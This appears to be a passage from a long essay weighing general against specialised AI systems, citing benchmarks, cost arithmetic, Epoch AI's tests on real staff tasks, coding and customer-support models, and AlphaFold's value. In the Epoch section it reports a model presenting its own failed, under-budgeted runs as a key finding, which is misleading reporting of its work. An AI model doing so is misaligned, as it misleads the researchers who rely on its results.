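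Ngo then argues that a job like chief executive supplies too little data to train an AI on it directly. Reinforcement learning often needs billions of training steps even for tasks much simpler than running a company. To use invented numbers, if 50,000 chief executives each made ten major decisions a year, they would produce 500,000 examples annually, and a developer would wait 2,000 years for a billion. The results of each decision may also take years to appear, and they depend on the firm's industry, culture and competitors, and on what governments do in the meantime. A simulator would have to reproduce all of that. Ngo concludes that an AI chief executive would have to learn to plan, reason and pick things up quickly on tasks with plenty of data, and then apply those abilities to running the company.

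Ngo conceded that narrow systems could do well where data is plentiful. He was confident that task-based training would produce superhuman driverless cars well before generalisation did, and he thought it might automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics if someone could collect the right data. He expected general systems to be able to do a chief executive's job before anyone completed the "herculean" effort of building a narrow system for it, though he did not claim that a narrow one was impossible. This forecast would matter less in a society that had banned general systems, because developers would then have as long as they needed to build the narrow one.

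The economic value of such jobs is hard to estimate. Ngo names entrepreneurs, policymakers and scientists who change their fields, all of whom are few but unusually influential. Ordinary jobs also have parts with little data. A hospital administrator may have thousands of past shift rotas to learn from but no record of what to do when a ward floods during a strike. Drexler would divide the administrator's work among services and give the rota to one of them. Handling the flood would still require either a person or a system that can apply what it has learned from other situations.

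A person could keep doing that part while narrow systems did the routine work. The loss from having no general system would then be limited to the time and skill that the person's work requires. The data argument therefore shows that narrow systems will probably leave gaps, but not how much those gaps are worth.

### What the bitter lesson implies

Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that building human knowledge into a program helps at first but progress then levels off. He identified search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computation grows. His evidence came from the history of several fields. Chess researchers had tried to capture how strong players think, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 won largely by searching through enormous numbers of moves. In speech recognition, statistical methods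 overtook systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, features that networks learned from images replaced those that researchers had designed by hand.

This history doesn't show that general models will displace specialised ones, because the winners in Sutton's examples were narrow too. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, could only play chess. Each example compared two ways of building a system for the same task, and the one that used less human knowledge and more computation won. Developers can scale narrow systems in the same way, as Meta did with its trillion-parameter advertising model.

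The lesson is bad news for specialized systems whose advantage comes from rules that experts wrote by hand. A legal program built around a lawyer's checklist is likely to lose its lead as learned systems improve. Systems whose advantage is exclusive data or a good simulator are better placed, because extra computation improves them too.

But more computation isn't enough without data to learn from. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate as many games as its developers have the computing power to run. A law firm with 4,000 old contracts can't generate real disputes about them in the same way. Ten times as much computing power spent on those contracts alone would soon stop helping, and the obvious remedy is to train on other legal documents, and then on other text. In fields like this, growing computation does push developers towards broader training, because of the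 shortage of data that Ngo described. That push is much weaker in fields such as advertising, where Meta has a constant supply of new examples.

Someone also has to pay for scaling. Meta can spend heavily on a narrow model because a small improvement applies to an advertising business that brought in $63 billion in one quarter. Few single tasks bring in close to that much, but the builder of a general model can earn revenue from thousands of tasks.

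### One training bill, many uses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of the cost argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Gwern quotes. Bostrom thought it infeasible to write special-purpose software for every task that a general intelligence could profitably do in a modern economy. The work would also take so long that some tasks would change and new ones would appear before it was finished. Software that could learn new tasks by itself would avoid the problem.

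Drexler's answer is that AI will automate the building of new services, which has become more plausible as models have learned to program. But the models that program best are general, so the cheapest way to build many narrow systems may be to use a general one.

Even if building each system becomes cheap, a general model has an advantage in how it spreads its training cost. The average cost of a request is roughly:

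cost per request = (training cost ÷ number of requests) + running cost

Suppose a general model costs $2 billion to train, handles a trillion requests and costs 1 cent per request to run. A specialist model costs $200,000 to train, handles a million requests and costs a tenth of a cent per request to run.

General model: ($2 billion ÷ 1 trillion) + $0.01 = 1.2 cents

Specialist: ($200,000 ÷ 1 million) + $0.001 = 20.1 cents

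The general model is cheaper per request even though it cost 10,000 times as much to train. The specialist would become cheaper at about 18 million requests, so the cost argument for general models is weak for very common tasks and strong for uncommon ones. The argument also assumes that the general model attracts enough customers before its developer replaces it, often within months. Anthropic still loses money despite rapidly growing revenue, so investors rather than buyers may currently be paying part of the cost.

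The buyer has costs too. A company with forty specialised systems pays to test, connect and maintain each one. When a tax form changes, the company may have to collect new examples and retrain the system that reads it, whereas with a general model it may only need to revise an instruction. However, relying on one supplier carries risks. A new version of a general model can improve all forty uses at once, but it can also break a few without warning, so a careful company would still have to test all forty.

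Analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis give a reason to doubt that shared costs matter most where AI earns the most revenue. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, predict that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come mainly from sectors that can earn a high return on frontier models, rather than from the economy as a whole. Their test covers eleven fields, including chip design, law, biology, finance and AI research, and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, add that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks.

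If they are right, much of the revenue will come from rich buyers with demanding work, who could afford purpose-built systems. Sharing the cost of training matters less to a chip designer with a large budget than to a small accountancy practice. But each of the eleven fields contains far more kinds of work than the 206 tasks SemiAnalysis assembled with 14 specialised data suppliers. General models could also still handle the cheaper tasks despite the price of Fable 5.2, since DeepSeek and OpenAI sell general models for a small fraction of that price.

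### How much of a job general models can do

All four arguments are partly about what general models could do. A general model has the advantages that Ngo and Bostrom describe only if its abilities transfer to real jobs, and the research group Epoch AI has tested this on its own staff's work. In an informal first test in February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho gave AI several of his own tasks, and it failed all of them. Epoch then built a larger test that gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

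Epoch graded the models' output by the standards it applies to employees, with 100 percent meaning it could safely hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October, in *We tried to automate Epoch*, that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. They warn that this doesn't mean the work was 65 percent of the way to being automated, because the models may have met only the easier requirements.

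Some of the failures were in judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. The models generally did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work. Ngo expected generalisation to matter most in open-ended work, so he may be right about what such jobs require even though current models don't yet meet the requirement.

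A second round in November tested newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models, however, matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

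The result is strong evidence that general models can't yet replace a researcher at Epoch, but "none on any task" makes the gap look somewhat wider than it is. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first try. Removing tasks that models can do biases the test toward ones they fail. Fable's average was 17 points higher in November than in October, which suggests rapid progress if the two rounds are comparable.

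A model's draft can be worth money even if Epoch would reject it. Suppose an analyst takes eight hours to write a report, but only five to check and repair a model's draft. The draft saves three hours. If checking and repairing it took nine hours, using it would waste an hour. As in Gwern's argument, the human check limits the gain, and the saving could grow sharply once a model is reliable enough to need little checking.

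Other recent assessments point to a similar gap between tasks and jobs. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning one as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He notes that this leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. When Kan and colleagues introduced SemiAnalysis's deliberately difficult test in early November, the best model scored 12 percent.

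These results should lower estimates of what general models are worth today, but they don't show that narrow systems are worth more. Epoch compared the models with its employees, not with systems built specifically to plan experiments or choose which findings to report. When Epoch automated part of its chart-making, it used Fable 5.1, a general model that could already do the job.

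## Whether general models beat specialised models at specialised tasks

Epoch's tests compared general models with people. Testing whether specialising improves an AI system requires giving a specialised model and a general one the same task. General models won most of the well-known comparisons up to 2025. In 2026 several companies reported that their own specialised models had beaten frontier models. But the best documented of these were general models that had been given extra training, so their results are better evidence for extra training than for building narrow systems.

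### Finance and medicine, 2023 to 2024

BloombergGPT was an early and expensive attempt at a specialised language model. Bloomberg, which sells financial data, trained the 50-billion-parameter model from scratch on text that was about half financial and half general. Wu, Irsoy and colleagues (2023) reported in *BloombergGPT* that the model beat open models of similar size on financial tests.

Li, Chan and colleagues compared BloombergGPT with OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023). On a test of linked questions about figures in company reports, GPT-4 scored 76 percent and BloombergGPT 43 percent. BloombergGPT did slightly better at picking out the names of people, companies and places in financial agreements, scoring 61 to GPT-4's 57. But the narrowest of the three systems tested on that task, a much older statistical method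 trained on labelled examples of such agreements, scored about 83.

Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, explain GPT-4's overall win with a trade-off between accuracy and generality. At a given level of complexity, a model can be more accurate only by covering less. A more complex model can have more of both. They write this as:

S = 1 − (A^α + G^α)^β

A is accuracy, G is generality, S is simplicity, and α and β set the shape of the curve. A system's complexity is 1 − S. The formula is a sketch rather than a measured law, and the scores in this example are invented. With α = 2 and β = 1, a specialist with an accuracy of 0.7 and a generality of 0.1 has a complexity of 0.7² + 0.1² = 0.5. A general model with scores of 0.8 and 0.6 has a complexity of 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. It beats the specialist on both measures but is twice as complex. At that complexity,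 a specialist could have an accuracy of more than 0.99.

On this account, GPT-4's win is weak evidence about specialisation itself, because OpenAI spent far more on its model than Bloomberg did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, while Bloomberg's processor time was probably worth a few million. The result is better evidence of how much training a general model's many customers can pay for.

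The best-known medical comparison has a similar problem. Google made Med-PaLM 2 by training its general model PaLM 2 further on medical questions. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) reported that it scored 86.5 percent on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Six months later, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023) reported that GPT-4 scored 90.2 percent with no medical fine-tuning.

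Their method, Medprompt, changes the input rather than the model. For each exam question, software finds the most similar questions in a training set and shows them to GPT-4, along with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for them earlier. It then asks the new question several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and takes the most common answer. This cut the share of wrong answers by 27 percent compared with Med-PaLM 2. GPT-4 still had help from medical examples, but it got them when answering rather than in training. A year later, *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), also from Microsoft, reported that OpenAI's o1-preview scored 96 percent without any of these steps.

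Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-4 came from different base models, so comparing them can't show what the medical training added. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* by comparing each of seven medical language models with the general model it came from. They also chose the best prompt for each model separately, because a prompt written for the medical model can make the general one look worse than it is. When the prompts included three worked examples, the medical model was better in 12 percent of comparisons, worse in 38 percent, and statistically tied in the rest. The general models had probably already been trained on a good deal of medical text, so more of it added little.

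### Contests in programming and mathematics

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two OpenAI systems, one specialised and one general. The specialised system, o1-ioi, was a version of the general model o1 with extra training in programming and a strategy OpenAI's engineers designed for the International Olympiad in Informatics. It split each problem into its scored parts and wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part. It then grouped programs that behaved alike, ranked them with tests it had generated, and submitted up to 50 per problem.

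In the 2024 contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field. OpenAI later ran o3, a newer general model, on the same problems with the same limit of 50 submissions. Without any contest strategy from the engineers, o3 scored about 396, above the gold-medal threshold of roughly 360. It had learned in training to check its work by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its output with that of a faster one.

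This fits Sutton's bitter lesson, since a learned strategy beat a hand-built one. But o3 was also a stronger model trained with more reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not report how o3 would have scored with the o1-ioi strategy added. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, o1-ioi would have scored 362 and also won gold, so much of its lower score came from difficulty choosing which programs to submit.

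General models overtook specialised ones in Olympiad mathematics within a year. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each scored 35, enough for gold. Both read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the contestants' time limit of two 4.5-hour sessions.

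Both sides of that comparison combined general and specialised methods. Google had used a Gemini model to translate about a million problems into Lean for AlphaProof to practise on, so its specialised system depended on a general one. It had also trained the 2025 version of Gemini on mathematical reasoning and given it worked solutions and general hints about Olympiad problems. Specialised systems also improved in 2025. Aristotle, from the start-up Harmonic, solved the same five of the six problems as the two general models, with proofs that Lean could check.

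Since then general models have moved into formal proof, which was AlphaProof's speciality. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. In December 2026 Anthropic posted a paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) says that a formal version of the argument also passed proof checkers. Those checkers are narrow programs that use no machine learning, so the general models do the creative work and a narrow tool catches their mistakes.

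### Robots

Robotics has no comparison this direct. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, from the same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) tested general language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

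The two figures come from different tasks, one in a real factory and the other in a simulation, so the 35-point gap does not measure the value of specialising. A robot that fails four times in ten would still be useless on a production line. Google's robot models also derive from a general model. Google built the first Gemini Robotics model in 2025 by adding physical movements to the kinds of output that Gemini 2.0 could produce.

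### Specialised models that won in 2026

Intercom, now called Fin, makes software that answers customers' questions for other businesses and passes the ones it can't handle to people. In March 2026 it released its own model, Apex 1.0. According to figures the company gave VentureBeat, Apex fully resolved 73.1 percent of customers' issues, compared with 71.1 percent for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. That leaves about 7 percent fewer issues for human staff. Apex also answered 0.6 seconds faster than the next-fastest model and cost about a fifth as much to run as a frontier model.

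Fin built Apex from an open-weight model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but won't name that model. It then trained Apex by reinforcement learning on real support conversations, with a reward based on whether the customer's problem was solved. In *The age of vertical models is here*, Fin's chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, says nobody could copy the result without the company's billions of data points from past conversations. He also told VentureBeat that training on broad data had become "kind of a commodity." VentureBeat points out that if the starting model matters so little, Fin doesn't have much reason to keep its name secret.

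Fin's *General intelligence isn't the bottleneck* gives a more interesting reason to expect the lead to last. Before Apex, the company's software ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0, and three later Claude models did no better on the same job when the company tested them. Its chief AI officer, Fergal Reid, concludes that some tasks stop benefiting from extra general intelligence, much as a clothes shop gains little by hiring a Nobel-winning physicist as an assistant. But the software's instructions may have been tuned to Sonnet 4.0, which could have held back the later models. Fin reports that the next version, Apex 2.0, achieved 8.6 percent more confirmed resolutions than Apex 1.0, and credits the improvement partly to "a stronger base model". That suggests the task still benefited somewhat from general ability, although new training data contributed too.

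Fin has since made a model for requests that take several steps, such as those where it must apply a business's rules at each step. Fin reports that this model achieved 15 percent more confirmed resolutions than Claude Sonnet 5, the best frontier model the company tried. All of these figures come from Fin, which has a product to sell and chose which models to test.

The coding tool Cursor, renamed Grok Build in November 2026 according to Bonifacic (2026), *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, published much more about how it built its model. According to the Cursor Research Team (2026), *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the team started with Kimi K2.5, a general open-weight model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The team first trained it further on a large body of text, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on coding problems inside a copy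 of Cursor's own software, rewarding code that was correct, concise and well organised.

The team then tested Composer 2 on CursorBench, which it built from its own engineers' coding sessions, and on two public tests. The scores are percentages:

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 (its base) | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
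| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Cursor specialised Kimi K2.5 to make Composer 2, which scored 25 points higher than Kimi on Cursor's own test, enough to pass Opus 4.6 but not GPT-5.4. The gains on the public tests are smaller. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the improvement would be less than a point when measured against the 73.0 that Moonshot reports for Kimi K2.5. Composer 2 became much better at the work Cursor trained it for, in the software used for that training, and somewhat better at other coding.

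That may be what Cursor's customers need. The team argues that public tests are a poor guide to real programming because they describe each problem too fully and require only small changes. The median CursorBench task has 390 characters of instructions and requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines for the SWE-bench tasks. In one example, a user complains that a job reported failure although later attempts had succeeded. The cause is an error in a separate build tool, and the logs contain unrelated, misleading warnings. The tasks also come from private sessions, so other developers' models are unlikely to have been trained on the answers. However, Cursor both trained Composer 2 and wrote the test, and it ran rival models in software that Composer 2 had been trained in.

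A later table from Cursor includes stronger general models. Composer 2.5 scored 63.2 percent on a revised CursorBench, at an average cost of $0.55 a task. Claude Fable 5 scored 72.9 percent on its highest setting, at $18.02 a task. On its lowest setting it scored 64.2 percent at $5.70, about ten times Composer's price for a similar score. If the scores are read as the share of tasks done correctly, running a hundred tasks on Fable's highest setting instead of Composer costs $1,747 more and yields about ten more successes, or around $180 for each extra one. A company might pay that to fix a fault in its payment system, but not to tidy up an internal web page. These costs are based on published prices, and Cursor sets Composer's price, so $0.55 may not be what a task costs to run.

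Other companies report similar results. The software firm Callstack sells a coding model for React Native, a framework for building mobile apps. The model, *Apex* (unrelated to Fin's model), scores 87.8 percent on a React Native test and costs $7.72, while Claude Opus 5.5 scores 88.6 percent and costs $28.75. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, built a model on Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 to reduce costs.

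The banking-software company Backbase tested a small model, with 12 billion parameters, at a large American financial institution for seven months. Backbase had trained it to refuse when the available evidence didn't support an answer. Over 3,297 interactions, the share of customer queries it resolved was 7.1 percentage points higher than that of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to *Backbase banking AI beats GPT-4.1 in live deployment* (Bacudo, 2026). Live use with real customers is a better test than an exam, but OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, so it was more than a year behind the frontier when Backbase published the result in July 2026.

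### One agent or a team of specialists

Drexler proposed dividing a job among several specialised agents, as did Tomašev and colleagues. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested a version in which agents compete in a market instead of taking orders from a manager. Each agent has a rule for when to act, a fixed bid and a budget. At each step, the highest bidder among the agents whose rules apply acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward its action earns.

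Suppose a search agent bids 3 and finds the right company filing. A second agent then bids 5, calculates the answer from the filing and earns a reward of 10, so it gains 5. The search agent paid 3 but receives the second agent's bid of 5, so it gains 2 for making the answer possible. All agents pay rent from time to time, and new agents with altered instructions replace those that run out of money.

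Qi and colleagues tested agents on financial research, limiting each to one of four tools, such as web search or a database of company filings. They then added an agent with all four tools to see whether it would take over. Its copies multiplied briefly, then fell back to one, while the specialists in search and filings grew to between five and eight copies each. The researchers found that the generalist's instructions had become long and unfocused, whereas the specialists had developed more precise rules for their own part of the work.

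The team's advantage over a single agent is less clear. On the financial test, the team averaged 52.5 percent, against 45 for one agent with every tool. But the market had repeatedly rewritten the team's instructions but not the single agent's, and a rival method that let complete agents improve by sharing experience reached 50. On a set of mathematics problems, the single agent scored 51.9 percent, which was higher than the team's average of 43.9 but lower than its best run of 57.0.

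Anthropic's October guide, *Building agents* (2026), says that at several of its business customers one agent "frequently outperformed" a team of specialised subagents on quality, and often cost less and ran faster. The single agent had "skills", sets of instructions that it loaded only when needed. One company had about a dozen specialised agents behind a customer-facing one and found that they slowed it down and made its tone inconsistent. Cornelißen's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026) reports that another customer measured roughly double the speed after switching to one agent.

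Cornelißen's account of the guide also lists the reasons. Agents hand work over to each other as summaries, which lose details. Departments build overlapping agents and each improves its own part, but nobody measures the overall result. Anthropic adds that much of the structure was "doing work the model no longer needed done for it." If that is right, better general models will keep reducing the need for teams of agents.

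The guide still recommends subagents for work that can run in parallel, for checking results, and for tasks with so much material that a single agent's performance drops. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, had old and new versions of Cursor's agent teams build the database program SQLite from scratch, and found that better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

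Anthropic sells a general model and has an interest in customers using it for the whole job, though a team of agents often uses more tokens, which brings in more revenue. Anthropic doesn't name the customers, so the results are hard to check. An earlier Anthropic post made a similar point in more neutral terms. It reported that some teams spent months on elaborate multi-agent systems before finding that better instructions for one agent worked just as well.

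Anthropic and Qi and colleagues disagree about how to organise the work of a general model, so neither result is about narrow models. In *Economy of Minds*, every specialist in a given experiment was the same language model with different instructions and tools. The subagents in Anthropic's guide similarly have their own instructions, tools and working memory, and they run on a platform that sells Claude models.

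### Where each side tends to win

Specialised models do best when their developer has useful data that frontier developers lack. Fin has records of which answers solved customers' problems, and Cursor has its engineers' sessions. The medical models that Jeong and colleagues tested had mostly been trained on more of the same kind of text as their base models. A hospital with its own records of treatments and outcomes might gain more from specialising than a developer with another million journal articles.

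A clear measure of success also helps specialised models, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. Software can check whether code runs, and a support company can see whether a customer comes back with the same complaint. But frontier developers benefit just as much. They train heavily on mathematics and programming because results there are easy to score, and they can reproduce anything a specialist in Olympiad problems has. A specialist is safest when its task has a clear score and it has private data to train on. Even then the score can mislead, since a customer who gives up in frustration may look much like one whose problem is solved.

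Frontier models also keep improving, so a specialist model built on a general one has to be rebuilt on newer ones to keep its lead. Fin told VentureBeat that it planned to change base models over time. Each rebuild costs money but lets the specialist benefit from general developers' spending. BloombergGPT was trained from scratch, so it had no similarly cheap way to catch up with newer general models.

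General models have their largest advantage on text, code and ordinary images, because they are trained on so much of it. Narrow systems are strongest on other kinds of input, such as protein sequences, weather measurements and numerical tables in bank records. Hasan and colleagues note that simple statistical models that predict credit risk, fraud or which customers will leave are often more accurate than human judgement, though each can do only one job. A language model can process a bank's table as text, but most of what it has learned about language doesn't help it find which combination of 200 columns predicts a missed payment.

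Small, frequent decisions favour narrow systems even when the input is text. Besides Apex, Fin uses one model to identify a customer's language and another to decide when to call in a person. The second is half a second faster than a large language model doing the same job. *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports that the company also replaced GPT with a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen for summarising conversations.

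## AlphaFold and other narrow systems that lead their fields

The value of a narrow AI system can differ enormously from what its owner earns from it. AlphaFold won two of its creators a share of a Nobel Prize, but Google earned very little from it directly. The models that rank Meta's advertisements support more revenue than OpenAI and Anthropic collect together. Narrow systems also lead in weather forecasting and driverless cars. Some of these leading narrow systems now contain general models.

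### Why AlphaFold worked

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. By 2021 biologists had found the shapes of about 100,000 proteins, out of billions whose amino acid sequences they knew. Predicting the shape from the sequence alone had been an open problem for more than 50 years.

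Protein structure prediction suited machine learning unusually well. The system had to predict atomic positions from a sequence, and experiments could show whether the positions were right. Biologists had also spent decades depositing the structures they found in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), the company trained the system on about 170,000 of these structures.

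The field had a trustworthy test as well. Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP has given research teams the sequences of proteins with unpublished structures. The teams submit predictions, and the organisers compare them with the experimental results. The teams don't set the questions themselves, as Cursor does for its coding model, and they can't train on the answers. Most jobs have none of these advantages. For example, a chief executive's decisions have no fixed format, no public archive and no correct answers to check them against.

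AlphaFold 2, the version that entered CASP in 2020, starts by searching databases for related proteins in other species and lining up their sequences. If two amino acids touch when the protein is folded, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so positions that change together across the aligned sequences are probably close together in the folded protein.

The network keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another for every pair of positions in the protein, and repeatedly uses each to update the other. It updates the pairs in triangles because their distances have to be consistent. If A is 5 units from B and B is 5 from C, then A can't be more than 10 from C. A second stage turns the tables into coordinates for every atom except hydrogen, and the network feeds its answer back in several times to refine it. It also gives each amino acid a confidence score, which biologists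 can use to judge which parts of the prediction to trust.

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that AlphaFold's predictions of protein backbones had a median error of 0.96 ångströms at the 2020 CASP contest, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. AlphaFold's median score on CASP's main scale, which runs from 0 to 100, was 92.4. The organisers informally treat a score of about 90 as comparable with experiment.

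Training AlphaFold 2 took the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors running for a few weeks, which was modest even in 2020, partly because the designers built in a lot of biology, including the alignments and the triangles. Sutton's bitter lesson predicts that such advantages fade, and there are some signs of this. A later system, ESMFold, replaces the alignments with a language model trained on protein sequences and predicts structures from that, so it relies on more data and less biological design.

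### Successors to AlphaFold 2

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so drug designers need to know how the two fit together. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts the joint structure of proteins with DNA, RNA, ions and the small molecules that make up most medicines, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains. The model does less well on combinations unlike those in its training data, and many new drugs would involve such combinations.

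Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Google's parent Alphabet founded to build on AlphaFold, announced a successor called IsoDDE in February 2026. The company says IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest part of a test designed to expose weaknesses in such systems. It also reports that, on a set of antibodies and their targets, IsoDDE made high-quality predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2, an open model from 2025. IsoDDE also predicts how tightly a molecule will bind, which a structure alone doesn't show. Isomorphic hasn't released the system publicly, so outsiders have had little chance to test these claims.

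Other groups publish their models. In May 2026 Biohub, a research institute funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released ESMFold2 along with 1.1 billion predicted structures. Biohub says ESMFold2 beats AlphaFold 3 at predicting how proteins fit together. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, quote other scientists who are impressed, but one of them, Martin Steinegger, wants to know how the model handles proteins very different from known ones. His team had found that the first ESMFold was weak on unusual structures.

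A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin took several first places at the November 2026 CASP, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026). Its system runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects the best answer. Google DeepMind had by then dissolved its AlphaFold team. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reports that researchers elsewhere are continuing the work, and that predicting how proteins switch between shapes remains hard. Narrow systems in this field have therefore kept improving without the company that made the breakthrough, partly because it had published so much.

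### What AlphaFold is worth and what it earns

Google DeepMind released more than 200 million predicted protein structures for free in a database. *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used it. Fortune (2025) wrote that biochemists had found their "killer app" in protein folding while businesses were still looking for one.

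Hassabis and colleagues add that solving the same structures by experiment would have taken hundreds of millions of years. That estimate is a poor guide to the predictions' value, because nobody would have paid for most of those experiments. At a hypothetical $50,000 each, 200 million structures would cost $10 trillion, far more than the world spends on research in a year. The value of the predictions depends on what people do with them, and many will never be useful to anyone.

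*AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) is the best attempt to measure how people have used AlphaFold. It compares researchers whose work built on AlphaFold 2 with others in structural biology, using data on about 5 million papers, patents, clinical articles and protein structures. The AlphaFold group submitted 45 to 49 percent more experimentally determined structures. AlphaFold therefore seems to have led to more laboratory work, perhaps because a good prediction makes an experiment on an unfamiliar protein less risky.

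But the same researchers published only 2.5 percent more papers. Determining a structure is one step in a research project, and the other steps took as long as before. Papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were about twice as likely as ordinary ones to be cited in clinical articles, although the study found no such increase for individual researchers. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson warn that better-funded or more ambitious scientists may have been quicker to adopt AlphaFold, which would explain some of the difference. They also count a citation as a sign of use, although researchers cite many tools they haven't used.

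A tally of AI companies' sales would put AlphaFold's value close to zero. According to Scientific American, the decision to give it away reportedly caused friction inside Google because it brought prestige but little direct revenue. Isomorphic is Alphabet's attempt to capture some of the value. In 2023 it had no turnover and lost £60 million, according to Sifted. Late that year it signed partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis worth up to $2.9 billion. Lilly paid $45 million upfront, less than 3 percent of its deal's possible total, and most of the rest depends on results.

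Investors expect much more. In November 2026 Isomorphic raised $5 billion, bringing its total to $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). But investors are betting on future revenue, and the results that Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported with the announcement were still preclinical, meaning that no patient had yet taken one of its drugs in a trial.

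### How much of drug development a better prediction can speed up

*How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul, Mytelka and colleagues, 2010) estimated how long each stage of developing a drug takes. Finding a molecule that acts on the chosen protein and improving it took about 4.5 years. Laboratory and animal safety tests took another year, human trials 6.5 years, and approval and launch 1.5 years, for a total of 13.5 years.

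Structure prediction mainly helps with the first 4.5 years. If AI made that work instantaneous, nine years would remain, and the whole process would be only 1.5 times as fast:

13.5 ÷ (13.5 − 4.5) = 1.5

Amdahl's law limits the gain here, as it does when a person has to check a program's work. Better predictions could be worth more if they reduced failures. By the 2010 estimates, only about 12 percent of drugs that entered human trials reached the market, so doubling that rate would double the number of drugs from the same number of trials. But the worst losses came in Phase 2, when a drug first has to show that it helps patients. Only about a third of drugs passed that phase. A molecule can fit its protein perfectly and still fail because blocking that protein doesn't help with the disease.

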